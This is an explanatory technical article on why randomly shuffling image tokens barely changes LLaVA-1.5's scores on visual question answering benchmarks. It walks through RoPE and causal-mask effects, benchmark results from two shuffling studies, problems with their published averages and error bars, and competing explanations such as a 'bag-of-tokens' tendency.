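# Why shuffling image tokens barely changes LLaVA's scores on general visual question answering

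## How a LLaVA-style model reads an image, and what shuffling changes

LLaVA, short for Large Language and Vision Assistant, is a family of open-source vision-language models, which take a picture and a question in ordinary language and produce a written answer. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first one, and LLaVA-1.5 followed later that year. A vision network turns the picture into a list of vectors, a small second network converts those vectors into the format that a language model uses for words, and the language model generates an answer from the converted vectors and the question. Many later systems copy this design, and "LLaVA-style model" refers to any model that uses it.

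Researchers usually test LLaVA-style models on visual question answering benchmarks, which are fixed sets of pictures and questions with known answers. In 2024 and 2025, two groups ran these tests with the image vectors in random order, and LLaVA-1.5 lost at most a few points on most of the benchmarks they tried. What this result means depends on where the model's computation uses the order of the vectors.

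### From picture to sequence

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, which consists of three networks: the vision encoder CLIP, a projector, and the language model Vicuna. Most shuffling experiments use LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose language model has about seven billion parameters.

CLIP comes from earlier work on matching pictures with their captions. The variant in LLaVA-1.5 takes a picture of 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into square patches 14 pixels wide, which gives

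$$N = \frac{336 \times 336}{14 \times 14} = 24 \times 24 = 576$$

patches. CLIP turns the pixels $x_m$ of patch number $m$ into a vector and adds a position embedding $p_m$, a learned vector that belongs to that place in the grid, whatever the picture shows there:

$$z_m = E x_m + p_m .$$

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, describes this addition as happening before the first layer of the encoder. The 576 sums then go through 24 transformer layers, in which every patch exchanges information with every other patch. The output for patch $m$ therefore depends on the whole picture and on the patch's position, not only on its own 14 by 14 pixels. *X-LLaVA* (2024), a bilingual successor, gives the output as a matrix of 576 rows, one per patch, and 1,024 columns.

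The vectors then pass through the projector. In the first LLaVA, this was a single matrix $W$, which gave the projected vectors $H = WZ$. LLaVA-1.5 replaces the matrix with a small two-layer network, with a nonlinear function (GELU) between the layers, which widens each vector from 1,024 numbers to the 4,096 that Vicuna-7B uses for a word. The projector handles each of the 576 vectors separately, so reordering them just before the projector has the same effect as reordering them just after it. The 576 projected vectors are the visual tokens.

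The 576 visual tokens enter the language model in raster order, left to right and row by row from the top, so the patch in row $r$ and column $c$ has the number $m = 24(r-1) + c$. A short system message comes before them and the question comes after, and the model then produces its answer one token at a time. When training the original LLaVA, Liu and colleagues chose at random whether the image or the question came first in the opening turn. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of vision-language models, gives the image-first order as standard for LLaVA, and the shuffling experiments below assume it.

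LLaVA-1.5 was trained only on image tokens in raster order, so its language model had no training on shuffled ones. The first stage trained the projector on 558,000 examples, and the second trained the projector and the language model together on 665,000.

### Attention, RoPE and the causal mask

Vicuna-7B, the language model in LLaVA-1.5, has 32 layers (*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many*, 2026). Each layer updates every token's vector in two steps. An attention step brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward step then transforms each vector by itself. Irie (2025) points out in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* that attention is the only part of the layer that processes the sequence as a sequence. Token order can therefore affect a layer's output only through the attention step.

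From the vector at position $t$ the layer computes a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, each by multiplication with a learned matrix. The attention score $A_{ts}$ measures how well the query at position $t$ fits the key at position $s$. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the weighted average of the values:

$$\alpha_{ts} = \frac{\exp A_{ts}}{\sum_{u \le t} \exp A_{tu}}, \qquad o_t = \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{ts}\, v_s .$$

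Each layer runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel. Vicuna-7B has 32 heads per layer, each with queries and keys of $d = 128$ numbers.

If the score were just the inner product of query and key, it would contain nothing about position. Vicuna adds position with RoPE, the rotary position embedding of Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. Pair number $b$ (counting from 0 to 63) turns by

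$$\omega_b = 10000^{-2b/d}$$

radians for each place in the sequence. Write $R_t$ for the matrix that performs all these rotations at position $t$. Rotating the query by its position and the key by its own, and then taking the inner product, leaves only the difference of the two angles. In the notation of *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026), with one step added:

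$$A_{ts} = \frac{(R_t q_t)^{\mathsf T}(R_s k_s)}{\sqrt d} = \frac{q_t^{\mathsf T} R_{s-t}\, k_s}{\sqrt d}.$$

The positions $t$ and $s$ now appear only through the offset $s-t$, so two tokens with given contents get the same score at positions 10 and 15 as at positions 400 and 405. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) derives this property in the same way.

The fastest pair turns by one radian (about 57 degrees) per place, and the slowest turns by little more than a ten-thousandth of a radian. A shift of a single place can therefore affect a head that relies on the fast pairs, while a shift of several hundred places hardly affects one that relies on the slow pairs.

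RoPE counts positions in a one-dimensional sequence, but a picture has two dimensions. Two patches side by side are 1 apart in the sequence, while two patches one above the other are 24 apart. The last patch of a row and the first patch of the next are also 1 apart, although they lie at opposite edges of the picture. Even the normal order therefore gives the language model a rather distorted version of the layout. *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (2024) and *MCA-LLaVA* (2025) both treat this mismatch as a defect and propose other ways to number the tokens. The first uses rings around the centre of the picture, and the second uses the number of steps along rows and columns between two patches.

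The other ingredient is the causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. This is why the sums in the formulas above run only over $s \le t$. *StableMask* (2024) writes the same rule by adding minus infinity to the score of every later token, which makes its weight zero. Since the question comes after the picture, every question token can attend to all 576 visual tokens, but no visual token can attend to the question. The language model's internal vectors for the picture therefore do not depend on the question.

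Under the causal mask, the first visual token can attend only to the system message and itself, while the last can also attend to all the other visual tokens. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) treats this asymmetry as a source of position information separate from RoPE, because the number of terms in the softmax sum grows along the sequence and the effect disappears if one removes the mask and lets attention run in both directions.

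### Token shuffling and patch shuffling

Token shuffling acts between the projector and the language model. Collect the visual tokens as the 576 rows of a matrix $H$, and let $\Pi$ be a random permutation matrix, a square table of zeros with exactly one 1 in each row and each column. The language model then receives

$$H' = \Pi H$$

in place of $H$. The rows of $H'$ are the rows of $H$, number for number, in another order. Write $\sigma(m)$ for the slot in which patch $m$ ends up. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, did this to LLaVA-1.5-7B, and Lee, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Large Language and Vision Models*, to that model and two later ones from the LLaVA family.

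When image tokens are shuffled, each token takes the position number of its new slot. If a patch from the bottom right corner lands in the first slot, RoPE rotates its query and key by the angle for the first slot. If each token instead kept its old number, every offset between tokens would stay the same, and only the causal mask would apply to a new order. Position numbers and token order can be changed separately in practice. For instance, *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) describes an experiment that mirrors the position numbers within each row of the image and treats token order as a separate matter. The shuffling in Qi's and Lee's experiments changes both at once.

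Patch shuffling is a different operation with a confusingly similar name. Here the experimenter cuts up the picture itself, rearranges the pieces like a scrambled jigsaw, and gives the result to the vision encoder. Lee and colleagues ran this test too, with grids of 2, 4, 8 and 14 pieces to a side. CLIP adds its position embeddings after the rearrangement, so a piece of sky that has moved to the bottom gets the embedding for the bottom. Its neighbours have changed as well, and since every patch exchanges information with every other inside the encoder, all 576 output vectors come out different. In the notation of Lee's paper, with $f_V$ for the encoder, $f_P$ for the projector and $I$ for the picture, the language model receives

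$$\Pi\, f_P(f_V(I)) \quad \text{under token shuffling, and} \quad f_P(f_V(\text{scrambled } I)) \quad \text{under patch shuffling.}$$

Patch shuffling and token shuffling differ because CLIP has position embeddings and because the cuts don't always follow the borders of its patches. For example, a grid of 14 pieces to a side cuts a 336-pixel picture into pieces 24 pixels wide, while CLIP's patches are 14 pixels wide, so many patches contain parts of unrelated pieces. Patch shuffling gives the language model an encoding of a scrambled picture, with the tokens in raster order. Token shuffling gives it the encoding of the intact picture with its tokens out of order, so a model could cope with one kind of shuffling and fail at the other.

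### Four tokens

A function is permutation invariant if reordering its inputs doesn't change its output. A sum, for example, is the same whatever order the numbers are added in. Lee and colleagues call LLaVA models permutation invariant because shuffling the image tokens lowered their scores so little, but this is a much weaker property. A benchmark scores only the final answer, so the probability of a "yes" can drop from 90 to 70 percent without changing the score.

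Four tokens are enough to settle whether the language model is strictly permutation invariant. Three are visual tokens, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the fourth is a question token $q$ that comes after them. For simplicity, each token is a single number, with $a=6$, $b=3$, $c=0$ and $q=3$. We leave out RoPE for now and assume that each token attends equally to itself and every token before it, so a layer replaces each number with the average of the numbers up to and including its own.

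In one layer the question token gets $(6+3+0+3)/4 = 3$. It gets 3 whatever the order of the visual tokens, because the average is over the same four numbers. The attention weights don't have to be equal for this to hold. Without RoPE, the score between $q$ and $a$ depends only on the contents of those two tokens, and the softmax divides by a sum over the same four tokens in any order. So $a$ has the same weight in any position, and the weighted average has the same terms. The same is true for every later question token. A one-layer model without position encoding would give exactly the same answer if the visual tokens were shuffled, apart from rounding errors.

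A second layer breaks this, because the visual tokens have attended to one another in the first.

| Order | Visual tokens after layer 1 | $q$ after layer 1 | $q$ after layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a, b, c, q$ | $a=6$, $b=4.5$, $c=3$ | 3 | 4.125 |
| $b, a, c, q$ | $b=3$, $a=4.5$, $c=3$ | 3 | 3.375 |
| $c, b, a, q$ | $c=0$, $b=1.5$, $a=3$ | 3 | 1.875 |

In the first row, $a$ comes first and can attend only to itself, so it stays at 6. In the last row, it comes third and can also attend to $b$ and $c$, so averaging lowers it to 3. The question token in layer 2 averages over these altered numbers, and its result differs from row to row solely because of the causal mask.

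Irie makes this argument, using the swap of $a$ and $b$ as his example, and calls it common knowledge that the field lost. A language model with a causal mask and more than one layer is sensitive to order even without position encodings. The usual claim, made in *StableMask* and many other places, is that a transformer without position encodings is insensitive to reordering. That is true of attention without a mask, in the sense that reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way, so any later step that reads the outputs as a set gets the same result. Irie points to work from 2019 in which he and his co-authors trained language models of 12, 24 and 42 layers without position encodings, and the models performed well.

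RoPE already breaks the symmetry in the first layer. Suppose a pair of numbers turns by one radian per place, and the key of $a$ points in the same direction as the query of $q$, with lengths that multiply to 2. (The division by $\sqrt d$ only rescales the scores.) With $a$ in the first slot and $q$ in the fourth, the offset is 3 and the score is $2\cos 3 \approx -1.98$. Moving $a$ to the third slot changes the score to $2\cos 1 \approx 1.08$. After the exponential in the softmax, the same token's weight before normalization is about 21 times larger. For the slowest-turning pair in Vicuna-7B, by contrast, the two scores agree to six decimal places.

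Vicuna uses both RoPE and the causal mask in its 32 layers, so its architecture does not guarantee the same answer when the image tokens are shuffled. If the scores hardly change, the reason must be what the model learned, what the image vectors contain, or the questions in the benchmarks.

The toy example indicates what would make order matter little in a trained model. If each visual token attended only to itself, $a$, $b$ and $c$ would stay at 6, 3 and 0 in every order, and the question token would get the same average in layer 2 and every later layer. If the question tokens also selected visual tokens by content, through pairs of numbers that RoPE rotates slowly, RoPE would have less effect too. A network that can use order could therefore learn to behave almost as if it couldn't. Experiments are needed to show whether LLaVA's language model learned this.

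### How large the disturbance is

A random permutation of 576 tokens is a severe rearrangement. On average a token moves

$$\frac{N^2-1}{3N} = \frac{576^2-1}{3\times 576} \approx 192$$

places, a third of the length of the whole picture sequence. The expected number of tokens that stay where they were is exactly one, and in about 37 percent of shuffles not a single token keeps its slot. If one read the shuffled sequence as though it were still in raster order, the average patch would appear about eight rows and eight columns away from where it belongs.

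Shuffling also separates neighbouring patches. The grid contains 552 pairs of patches that lie side by side in a row, and in raster order the two patches in each pair occupy adjacent slots. After a random shuffle, on average, only about two pairs still do, and in about one of those the left patch comes before the right one. The shuffle also removes the regular spacing of 24 slots between a patch and the one below it.

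RoPE turns these displacements into angles. Before shuffling, the attention score between a question token at position $t$ and patch $m$ contains the rotation $R_{m-t}$ (counting positions from the first visual token). After shuffling, it contains $R_{\sigma(m)-t}$, so the offset changes by exactly the distance the patch moved. The effect varies widely across the 64 channel pairs in each head. For a typical move of 192 places, the fastest pair turns through about thirty full circles, so its final angle is close to arbitrary. But 27 of the pairs turn by less than one radian, and the slowest turns by only about a fiftieth of a radian, so shuffling barely disturbs it.

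Shuffling also changes which patches can draw information from which under the causal mask. The 576 patches form 165,600 pairs, and a random shuffle reverses the order of half of them on average. In each reversed pair, the patch that could draw information from the other no longer can, and the other now can. In raster order, the top left patch receives nothing from the rest of the image inside the language model, while the bottom right patch can receive information from all of it. Shuffling assigns these positions to random patches. It also randomizes which patches sit closest to the question, which in raster order are always those in the bottom row.

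Shuffling the image tokens destroys the original order of the patches and the sequence distances between them and from each patch to the question. The same 576 vectors still fill the same 576 slots. The question follows at the same positions, with its words in order, and its tokens can still attend to every visual token. The contents of the vectors do not change, including any information they may contain about where their patches lay in the picture.

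## What happened to the scores when the tokens were shuffled

Qi and colleagues compared LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores on four benchmarks with its image tokens in raster order and in random order. They reasoned that shuffling the tokens would lower the scores severely if token order carried much spatial information, but the scores did not drop severely.

| Benchmark | What it asks | Raster order | Shuffled | Change |
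|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | Short everyday questions about photographs | 78.2 | 77.35 | −0.85 |
| POPE | Whether a named object is in the picture, yes or no | 87.3 | 87.10 | −0.20 |
| GQA | Questions about objects, their properties and their relations, often in several steps | 61.36 | 58.62 | −2.74 |
| CV-Bench 2D | Multiple-choice questions on the number of objects and their relative positions | 56.59 | 56.26 | −0.33 |

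GQA has the largest loss, about 4.5 percent of the original score. The exact loss is slightly uncertain because another table in the paper lists the unshuffled model's score as 61.46, which would make the loss 2.84 points.

The result on CV-Bench 2D is the most surprising, since nearly half of its roughly 1,400 questions are about where things are. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* counts 383 questions on left and right and 267 on above and below. Qi and colleagues report only the overall score, so a gain on the counting questions could hide a loss on the position questions. The model's score on the position questions may also have had little room to fall, because each question has two options and guessing gets about half of them right.

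Qi and colleagues also built a benchmark, 2DS, to rule out answers based on what usually appears together in photographs. It has 500 synthetic images with two to six coloured shapes and 3,000 questions, such as whether the circle is below the square. With the tokens in raster order, LLaVA-1.5 answers 56.63 percent correctly. It scores 71 to 80 percent on questions about a place in the image, depending on how the question identifies the object, but only 34 to 39 percent on questions about the position of one shape relative to another.

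Their table of shuffled scores omits 2DS. However, *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* cites a finding that shuffling sharply lowers LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on a synthetic benchmark without such shortcuts, but barely changes its score on CV-Bench. The description of the synthetic benchmark fits 2DS, though the paper gives no number for the drop. If the finding is right, even LLaVA-1.5 is robust to shuffling only on some kinds of question.

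### Ten benchmarks, three models

Lee and colleagues tested three models on ten benchmarks, shuffling the tokens over five runs. The first model is again LLaVA-1.5. The second, LLaVA-NeXT, keeps CLIP and Vicuna but accepts pictures at up to four times the resolution and divides them into a grid of tiles. Its developers trained it on 1.3 million instruction examples, about twice as many as LLaVA-1.5.

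The third model, LLaVA-OneVision, replaces both large networks. Its vision encoder, SigLIP, turns a 384-by-384-pixel picture into 729 tokens, and its language model, Qwen2, generates the answer. Its training set is even larger, with 3.2 million single-image examples and another 1.6 million multimodal ones.

The table gives scores out of 100 on the nine benchmarks. Each cell lists the score for raster order first and the score after shuffling second.

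| Benchmark | What it asks | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-NeXT | LLaVA-OneVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMVP | Questions on pairs of similar pictures that differ in, say, orientation or number | 34.67 → 36.00 | 36.67 → 37.33 | 60.67 → 59.33 |
| Q-Bench | Image quality, such as clarity, colour and distortion | 59.73 → 59.60 | 63.55 → 62.54 | 77.26 → 76.99 |
| MMStar | Mixed questions that its makers selected because they need the picture | 34.20 → 33.33 | 37.80 → 36.87 | 59.87 → 54.93 |
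| MM-Vet | Open questions that combine skills such as recognition, reading and arithmetic | 31.50 → 30.40 | 43.50 → 43.40 | 57.80 → 47.60 |
| LLaVA-W | Conversation, description and reasoning about 24 varied images | 67.50 → 66.20 | 75.50 → 75.80 | 87.40 → 82.30 |
| MathVista | Mathematical problems that come with a figure | 24.70 → 21.20 | 32.00 → 21.70 | 61.80 → 53.50 |
| SQA-IMG | Multiple-choice science questions with a picture | 65.59 → 65.44 | 62.12 → 62.12 | 94.00 → 89.24 |
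| ChartQA | Questions about charts | 16.92 → 14.08 | 66.06 → 34.55 | 93.52 → 58.26 |
| AI2D | Multiple-choice questions about science diagrams | 53.34 → 52.69 | 64.02 → 64.02 | 81.25 → 75.58 |

The tenth benchmark, MME, is a set of yes-or-no questions in 14 categories, from whether an object is present to translation and simple code. It is scored out of 2,800 points. After shuffling, LLaVA-1.5's score rose a little, LLaVA-NeXT's rose from about 1,874 to 1,890, and LLaVA-OneVision's fell from about 1,983 to 1,964.

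The results for LLaVA-1.5 agree with those of Qi and colleagues. The model's largest drop is 3.5 points, on MathVista, and its score on MMVP rises by 1.33 points, or four questions out of 300.

Shuffling the image tokens lowers LLaVA-NeXT's score by 31.5 points on ChartQA and 10.3 on MathVista. On the other seven benchmarks in the table, its gains and losses add up to a net loss of about one point. For this model, the effect of token order depends almost entirely on the type of question. A later section discusses why the score drops so much on charts.

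LLaVA-OneVision, by contrast, loses points on every benchmark in the table, including 10.2 on MM-Vet and 5.7 on AI2D. Even without ChartQA and MathVista, its average loss is 4.6 points. Lee and colleagues conclude that models of this family process an image globally, whatever the order of its patches. This describes LLaVA-1.5 reasonably well but fits LLaVA-OneVision poorly.

The scores are compatible with newer models relying more on token order, but part of the difference may come from how well each model scored before shuffling. LLaVA-1.5 answers only about 17 percent of the chart questions correctly in raster order, so it could not have lost 30 points. As a share of the original score, the losses on ChartQA are 17 percent for LLaVA-1.5, 48 percent for LLaVA-NeXT and 38 percent for LLaVA-OneVision, which narrows the gap between the old model and the new ones but doesn't close it. On MathVista,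 the losses are 14, 32 and 13 percent respectively, so LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-OneVision lose about the same share.

The comparison between the three models also can't isolate a cause, because resolution, training data, vision encoder and language model all change between LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-OneVision. An experiment that changed one of these at a time would be more informative.

### The published averages

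Lee and colleagues also summarize each model with a single average loss over the ten benchmarks, but these averages are misleading. For LLaVA-1.5, the average is 0.19 in the paper's text but 0.59 in the table.

For the other two models, the table gives 2.71 and 9.40. Both come from adding up the ten differences as they stand, with raw MME points and percentages in the same sum:

$$\text{LLaVA-NeXT: } \frac{-42.89 + 15.77}{10} \approx -2.71, \qquad \text{LLaVA-OneVision: } \frac{-75.84 - 18.2}{10} \approx -9.40 .$$

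The first number in each numerator is the sum over the nine benchmarks in the table, and the second is the change on MME. MME is scored out of 2,800, but one MME point counts as much in this average as one percentage point on ChartQA. LLaVA-NeXT's gain of 15.77 points is less than one percent of its MME score, but it offsets half of the model's loss on charts in the average.

Without MME, the mean losses are about 1.0 points for LLaVA-1.5, 4.8 for LLaVA-NeXT and 8.4 for LLaVA-OneVision. The models rank in the same order, but LLaVA-NeXT's loss is about three quarters larger than the published figure. The corrected mean is still a poor summary of LLaVA-NeXT's results, because it averages two very large losses with seven changes of about a point or less.

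Two of those seven changes are exactly zero. LLaVA-NeXT scores 62.12 on SQA-IMG and 64.02 on AI2D both before and after shuffling, and Lee and colleagues don't explain why. Exact ties are unlikely on test sets of roughly 2,000 and 3,000 questions. If shuffling switched one answer in ten between right and wrong, with gains and losses equally likely, the chance of a tie would be about 3 percent on SQA-IMG and 2 percent on AI2D, and the chance of both would be below one in a thousand.

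Ties would be more likely if shuffling changed very few answers, but they could also result from a copying error or from runs in which the shuffle did not take effect. Until someone repeats these two tests, the ties are weak evidence that LLaVA-NeXT ignores token order on science questions.

It is also unclear whether the shuffled scores are averages over the five runs. MMStar has 1,500 questions, and the three shuffled scores correspond to exactly 500, 553 and 824 correct answers. On MMVP, which has 300 questions, they correspond to 108, 112 and 178. An average over five runs would be a whole number of answers only about one time in five, so it is very unlikely that all six would be whole numbers. The table probably shows one run per model. If so, the scores are not averaged over different random orders, and the small changes are less reliable than the mention of five runs suggests.

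### Captions and three-dimensional scenes

A one-word answer may need only a little of the information in a picture, while a good description needs more. Qi and colleagues show one picture that LLaVA-1.5 describes accurately even with the image tokens in random order, but they give no scores for captions.

Captions are usually scored with CIDEr, which measures how many words and short phrases a caption shares with human-written captions and gives rare phrases more weight. There seems to be no CIDEr score for LLaVA-1.5 with shuffled tokens. The closest substitute is LLaVA-W, where some of the 60 questions ask for a detailed description. Shuffling changed the LLaVA-W score by −1.3 points for LLaVA-1.5, +0.3 for LLaVA-NeXT and −5.1 for LLaVA-OneVision. These changes are weak evidence about captioning because LLaVA-W has so few questions and mixes descriptions with other tasks.

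Caption scores under random token order do exist for a related kind of model. *Pts3D-LLM* (2025) studies a system that describes rooms and answers questions about them from 32 camera views. It builds on LLaVA-Video, a video model with seven billion parameters, and its language model receives 6,272 visual tokens. Each token is a sum of three vectors:

$$f_{\text{token}} = f_{\text{im}} + f_{\text{3d}} + f_{\text{pe}} .$$

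Each token contains features from the SigLIP image encoder, a description of the surface's shape at that point, and an encoding of where in the room the patch lies. Because every token explicitly includes its own location, the order of the sequence should matter less.

In normal order, the tokens enter view by view and patch by patch. For comparison, the tokens are shuffled into a new random order every time the network processes an input (a forward pass). The averages below come from ten training runs for normal order and three for random order.

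| Task | Normal order | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Describing an object in the room (Scan2Cap, CIDEr) | 83.0 | 77.8 |
| Answering questions about the room (ScanQA, CIDEr) | 103.4 | 97.3 |
| The same questions, exact matches only (percent) | 29.6 | 28.2 |
| Questions from the viewpoint of someone in the room (SQA3D, percent) | 59.2 | 58.2 |
| Locating an object from a description (ScanRefer, percent) | 60.2 | 58.0 |

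(CIDEr can exceed 100. The Scan2Cap score counts a caption only if the system has also located the object well enough, with at least half overlap between the predicted and the true box.)

Random order lowers every score by more than the variation between runs. The three captioning scores under random order are 75.8, 77.1 and 80.4. The paper also combines its measures into a score relative to an earlier published system, which is set at 100. On this scale, random order lowers captioning somewhat more (from 98.8 to 93.5) than question answering (from 100.3 to 96.2).

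In a second arrangement, an algorithm selects 4,096 tokens to cover the room and the camera positions evenly. These tokens have no natural order, so *Pts3D-LLM* compares several orders. With the tokens sorted by their original place in the video, three runs gave caption scores of 81.2, 80.9 and 81.0. With random order, the runs gave 75.4, 73.5 and 53.9. The last run accounts for most of the difference in the averages, so the main finding here may be that training with random order is unstable.

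The best order puts the tokens of each detected object together at the end of the sequence. Compared with video order, this raises the relative captioning score from 96.6 to 100.0, while the question answering score hardly changes (99.7 and 99.8). So for question answering, having a stable order seems to matter more than which one is used, but for captioning the choice also matters.

The wording "at every forward pass" suggests that these experiments, unlike those on LLaVA-1.5, also shuffled the tokens during training. If so, the model had a chance to learn to do without token order, and it still did worse than a model trained with a fixed order. The result therefore shows that order is useful for learning these tasks, but not how a trained model reacts when its tokens are shuffled for the first time.

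Shuffling a video also destroys more information than shuffling a photograph, because it mixes patches from 32 views and the sequence no longer indicates which patches belong to the same view. The underlying model had already been trained on ordinary video, and one epoch of further training may not be enough for it to adapt to a different order. *Pts3D-LLM* similarly notes that this earlier training may favour video order over other arrangements.

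### Newer models

Qi and Lee tested models from 2023 and 2024. Many newer ones give the language model a two-dimensional position code. In Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, for example, each visual token has separate numbers for time, row and column, and RoPE uses all three.

A shuffling score for Qwen2.5-VL would therefore be comparable with those for LLaVA-1.5 only if each token were given the row and column numbers of its new slot.

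Nobody seems to have published a test of this random shuffle on the Qwen models. The closest test is in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, which rearranges the tokens in regular patterns while each token keeps its own position numbers. It uses the left-right questions in CV-Bench and counts how many individual answers change.

For Qwen2.5-VL, with three and seven billion parameters, reversing the order of the tokens within each row changes 2.3 to 2.9 percent of the answers. Reversing the order of the rows, which should not affect left and right, changes 3.7 to 4.4 percent, and reading the picture column by column instead of row by row changes 3.1 to 3.9 percent. Reversing the tokens within rows therefore changes the fewest answers, although it would change the most if the model inferred left and right from token order.

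Reversing the token order within rows changes even fewer answers in two other models. It changes 2.0 percent of answers for InternVL3-2B, which numbers its tokens in a single sequence as LLaVA does, and 0.3 percent for Qwen3-VL-4B. On a second benchmark, What'sUp, it changes none of Qwen3-VL-4B's answers. The percentages for these two models cover only questions that the model answers correctly for both the original picture and its mirror image, which excludes those it got wrong or was guessing on.

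In normal order, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers 90.1 percent of the left-right questions correctly and Qwen3-VL-4B answers 93.2 percent correctly, so their stability is less likely to be due to guessing. But the rearrangements are much milder than a random shuffle. Reversing a row keeps each token in its row and neighbouring patches next to each other in the sequence, and the position numbers do not change.

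Some of the changed answers may be numerical noise, because the experiments compare the scores of the answer options at limited precision, and two options sometimes tie exactly. Over all conditions, this happens on 1.9 percent of the CV-Bench questions for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and on 6.1 percent for the smaller version. A very small disturbance can decide a tie either way, so ties could account for part of a change of two or three percent.

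The one exception came when the experimenters split a picture into two side-by-side tiles and encoded each separately, without an overview of the whole picture. The order of the tiles then affected the answers. LLaVA-NeXT also divides large pictures into tiles, so its tokens may depend on order in a way that LLaVA-1.5's do not. Left-right questions about photographs would still be a poor guide to charts, and there are no comparable figures for the newer models on ChartQA.

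### Error bars and changed answers

Neither Qi and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues give error bars for their shuffled scores. The scores might differ with another random order or another sample of questions. Repeating the shuffle measures the variation due to order. The variation due to the sample depends on the number of questions and on how many individual answers change, which can't be worked out from a total score.

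Let $p$ be the share of correct answers in raster order and $p'$ the share after shuffling. Write $a$ for the share of all questions that go from right to wrong, and $b$ for the share that go from wrong to right. Then

$$p-p' = a-b, \qquad a+b = (p-p') + 2b .$$

The loss is the share of answers that went from right to wrong minus the share, $b$, that went from wrong to right. The total share that switched is the sum of the two. On CV-Bench 2D, the loss is 0.33 points. The model got 43.41 percent of the questions wrong at first, so $b$ cannot be larger than that, and the total share that switched could be anywhere from 0.33 to about 87 percent. For POPE, where the model started at 87.3 percent, the same reasoning gives an upper limit of about 26 percent. The true figures are probably far below these limits, but the published scores are not enough to narrow the range. They also do not reflect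 cases in which one wrong answer replaced another.

The same quantities determine the statistical error. If the model answers the same $n$ questions in both conditions, the standard error of the loss is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{(a+b)-(a-b)^2}{n}} .$$

If one answer in ten switches between right and wrong, the standard error on CV-Bench 2D, which has about 1,400 questions, is 0.8 points. That is more than twice the reported loss, so the result is compatible with both no loss and a loss of almost two points. The GQA test set that developers usually use for LLaVA has about 12,600 questions, so its standard error is about 0.3 points. The loss of 2.74 points on GQA is clearly real, and would be even if half of the answers switched.

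Small test sets are much less precise. MM-Vet has 218 questions, so if one answer in five switched between right and wrong, the standard error would be about 3 points. This estimate is rough because MM-Vet gives partial credit. LLaVA-1.5's loss of 1.1 points is well within that error, but LLaVA-OneVision's loss of 10.2 points is not. The large losses on ChartQA are far beyond sampling error, however many answers switched.

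Counting the changed answers would only require saving each answer before and after shuffling, but the count would need a baseline, because vision-language models also change their answers for trivial reasons. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) tested many models with edits that preserve meaning, such as shifting the picture by a few pixels or rephrasing the question. Even GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed their answers to a substantial fraction of the questions after at least one such edit. If shuffling changed ten percent of LLaVA-1.5's answers and a small pixel shift changed nine percent, shuffling would be only slightly more disruptive than a trivial edit, whereas if the pixel shift changed only one percent, the result would show that token order matters to many individual answers, even if the total score stayed the same.

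Lan (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, found that a model's support for the correct answer could weaken even where its final answer stayed the same. When Lan removed a large share of the image tokens from several open models, their scores on a widely used hallucination benchmark fell only very slightly. The experiment removed tokens instead of reordering them, so it doesn't establish that shuffling weakens support in the same way. But POPE is also a hallucination benchmark, and its almost unchanged score after shuffling could hide a similar weakening. Neither of the two shuffling studies reports the probability of the correct answer before and after shuffling, which would show whether this happened.

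## The competing explanations, and earlier disputes over shuffled words and patches

Shuffling the visual tokens lowers LLaVA-1.5's scores only slightly on most benchmarks, and there are three possible explanations. The language model may not use the order of the tokens. It may answer mostly from language priors, which are what the question and general knowledge suggest without the picture. Or the benchmarks may contain few questions that depend on the picture's layout. Researchers debated very similar explanations a few years earlier, when language models stayed accurate on sentences with shuffled words, and some of their findings apply to LLaVA.

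### An unordered collection of tokens

Qi and colleagues argue that the language model ignores token order. They call this a "bag-of-tokens" tendency, after the bag of words, an old method that represents a text by the words in it and disregards their order. The argument runs as follows:

1. If the language model worked out spatial relations from token order, a random order would lower its scores severely.
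2. A random order lowered LLaVA-1.5's scores by less than three points on each of four benchmarks.
3. The model does badly on questions about relative position even in raster order.
4. Therefore the language model treats the visual tokens largely as an unordered collection, which helps to explain its poor spatial answers.

As the cause, Qi and colleagues propose the great length of the visual vectors, a claim that a later section examines.

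Lee and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 a single group of neighbouring visual tokens, removed all the others, and measured its scores on MMStar and MME. The scores depended on which group they kept, and groups from the centre of the image were the most informative. They infer that each token carries information about its own part of the image. Since the order of the tokens hardly affects the answers, they conclude that the language model processes images "globally". They suspect that training causes this, because the error signal comes mainly from the text of the answers.

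"Global" is a looser description than "bag of tokens". A model that combined information from every token and also used each patch's position would count as global, and it could answer spatial questions.

Both arguments show at most that the language model makes little use of token order. It would follow that the model lacks the picture's layout only if token order were the sole source of layout information, and it may not be. Because CLIP uses position embeddings, a visual token may contain information about where its patch lay, whatever the token's place in the sequence. The bag-of-tokens claim could therefore mean either that the model makes little use of token order but may still have layout information, or that it has no layout information.

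According to the lost-layout explanation, the language model receives something like a list of what is in the picture, such as a dog, a ball and some grass. That would be enough to name the objects but not to determine whether the dog is to the left of the ball.

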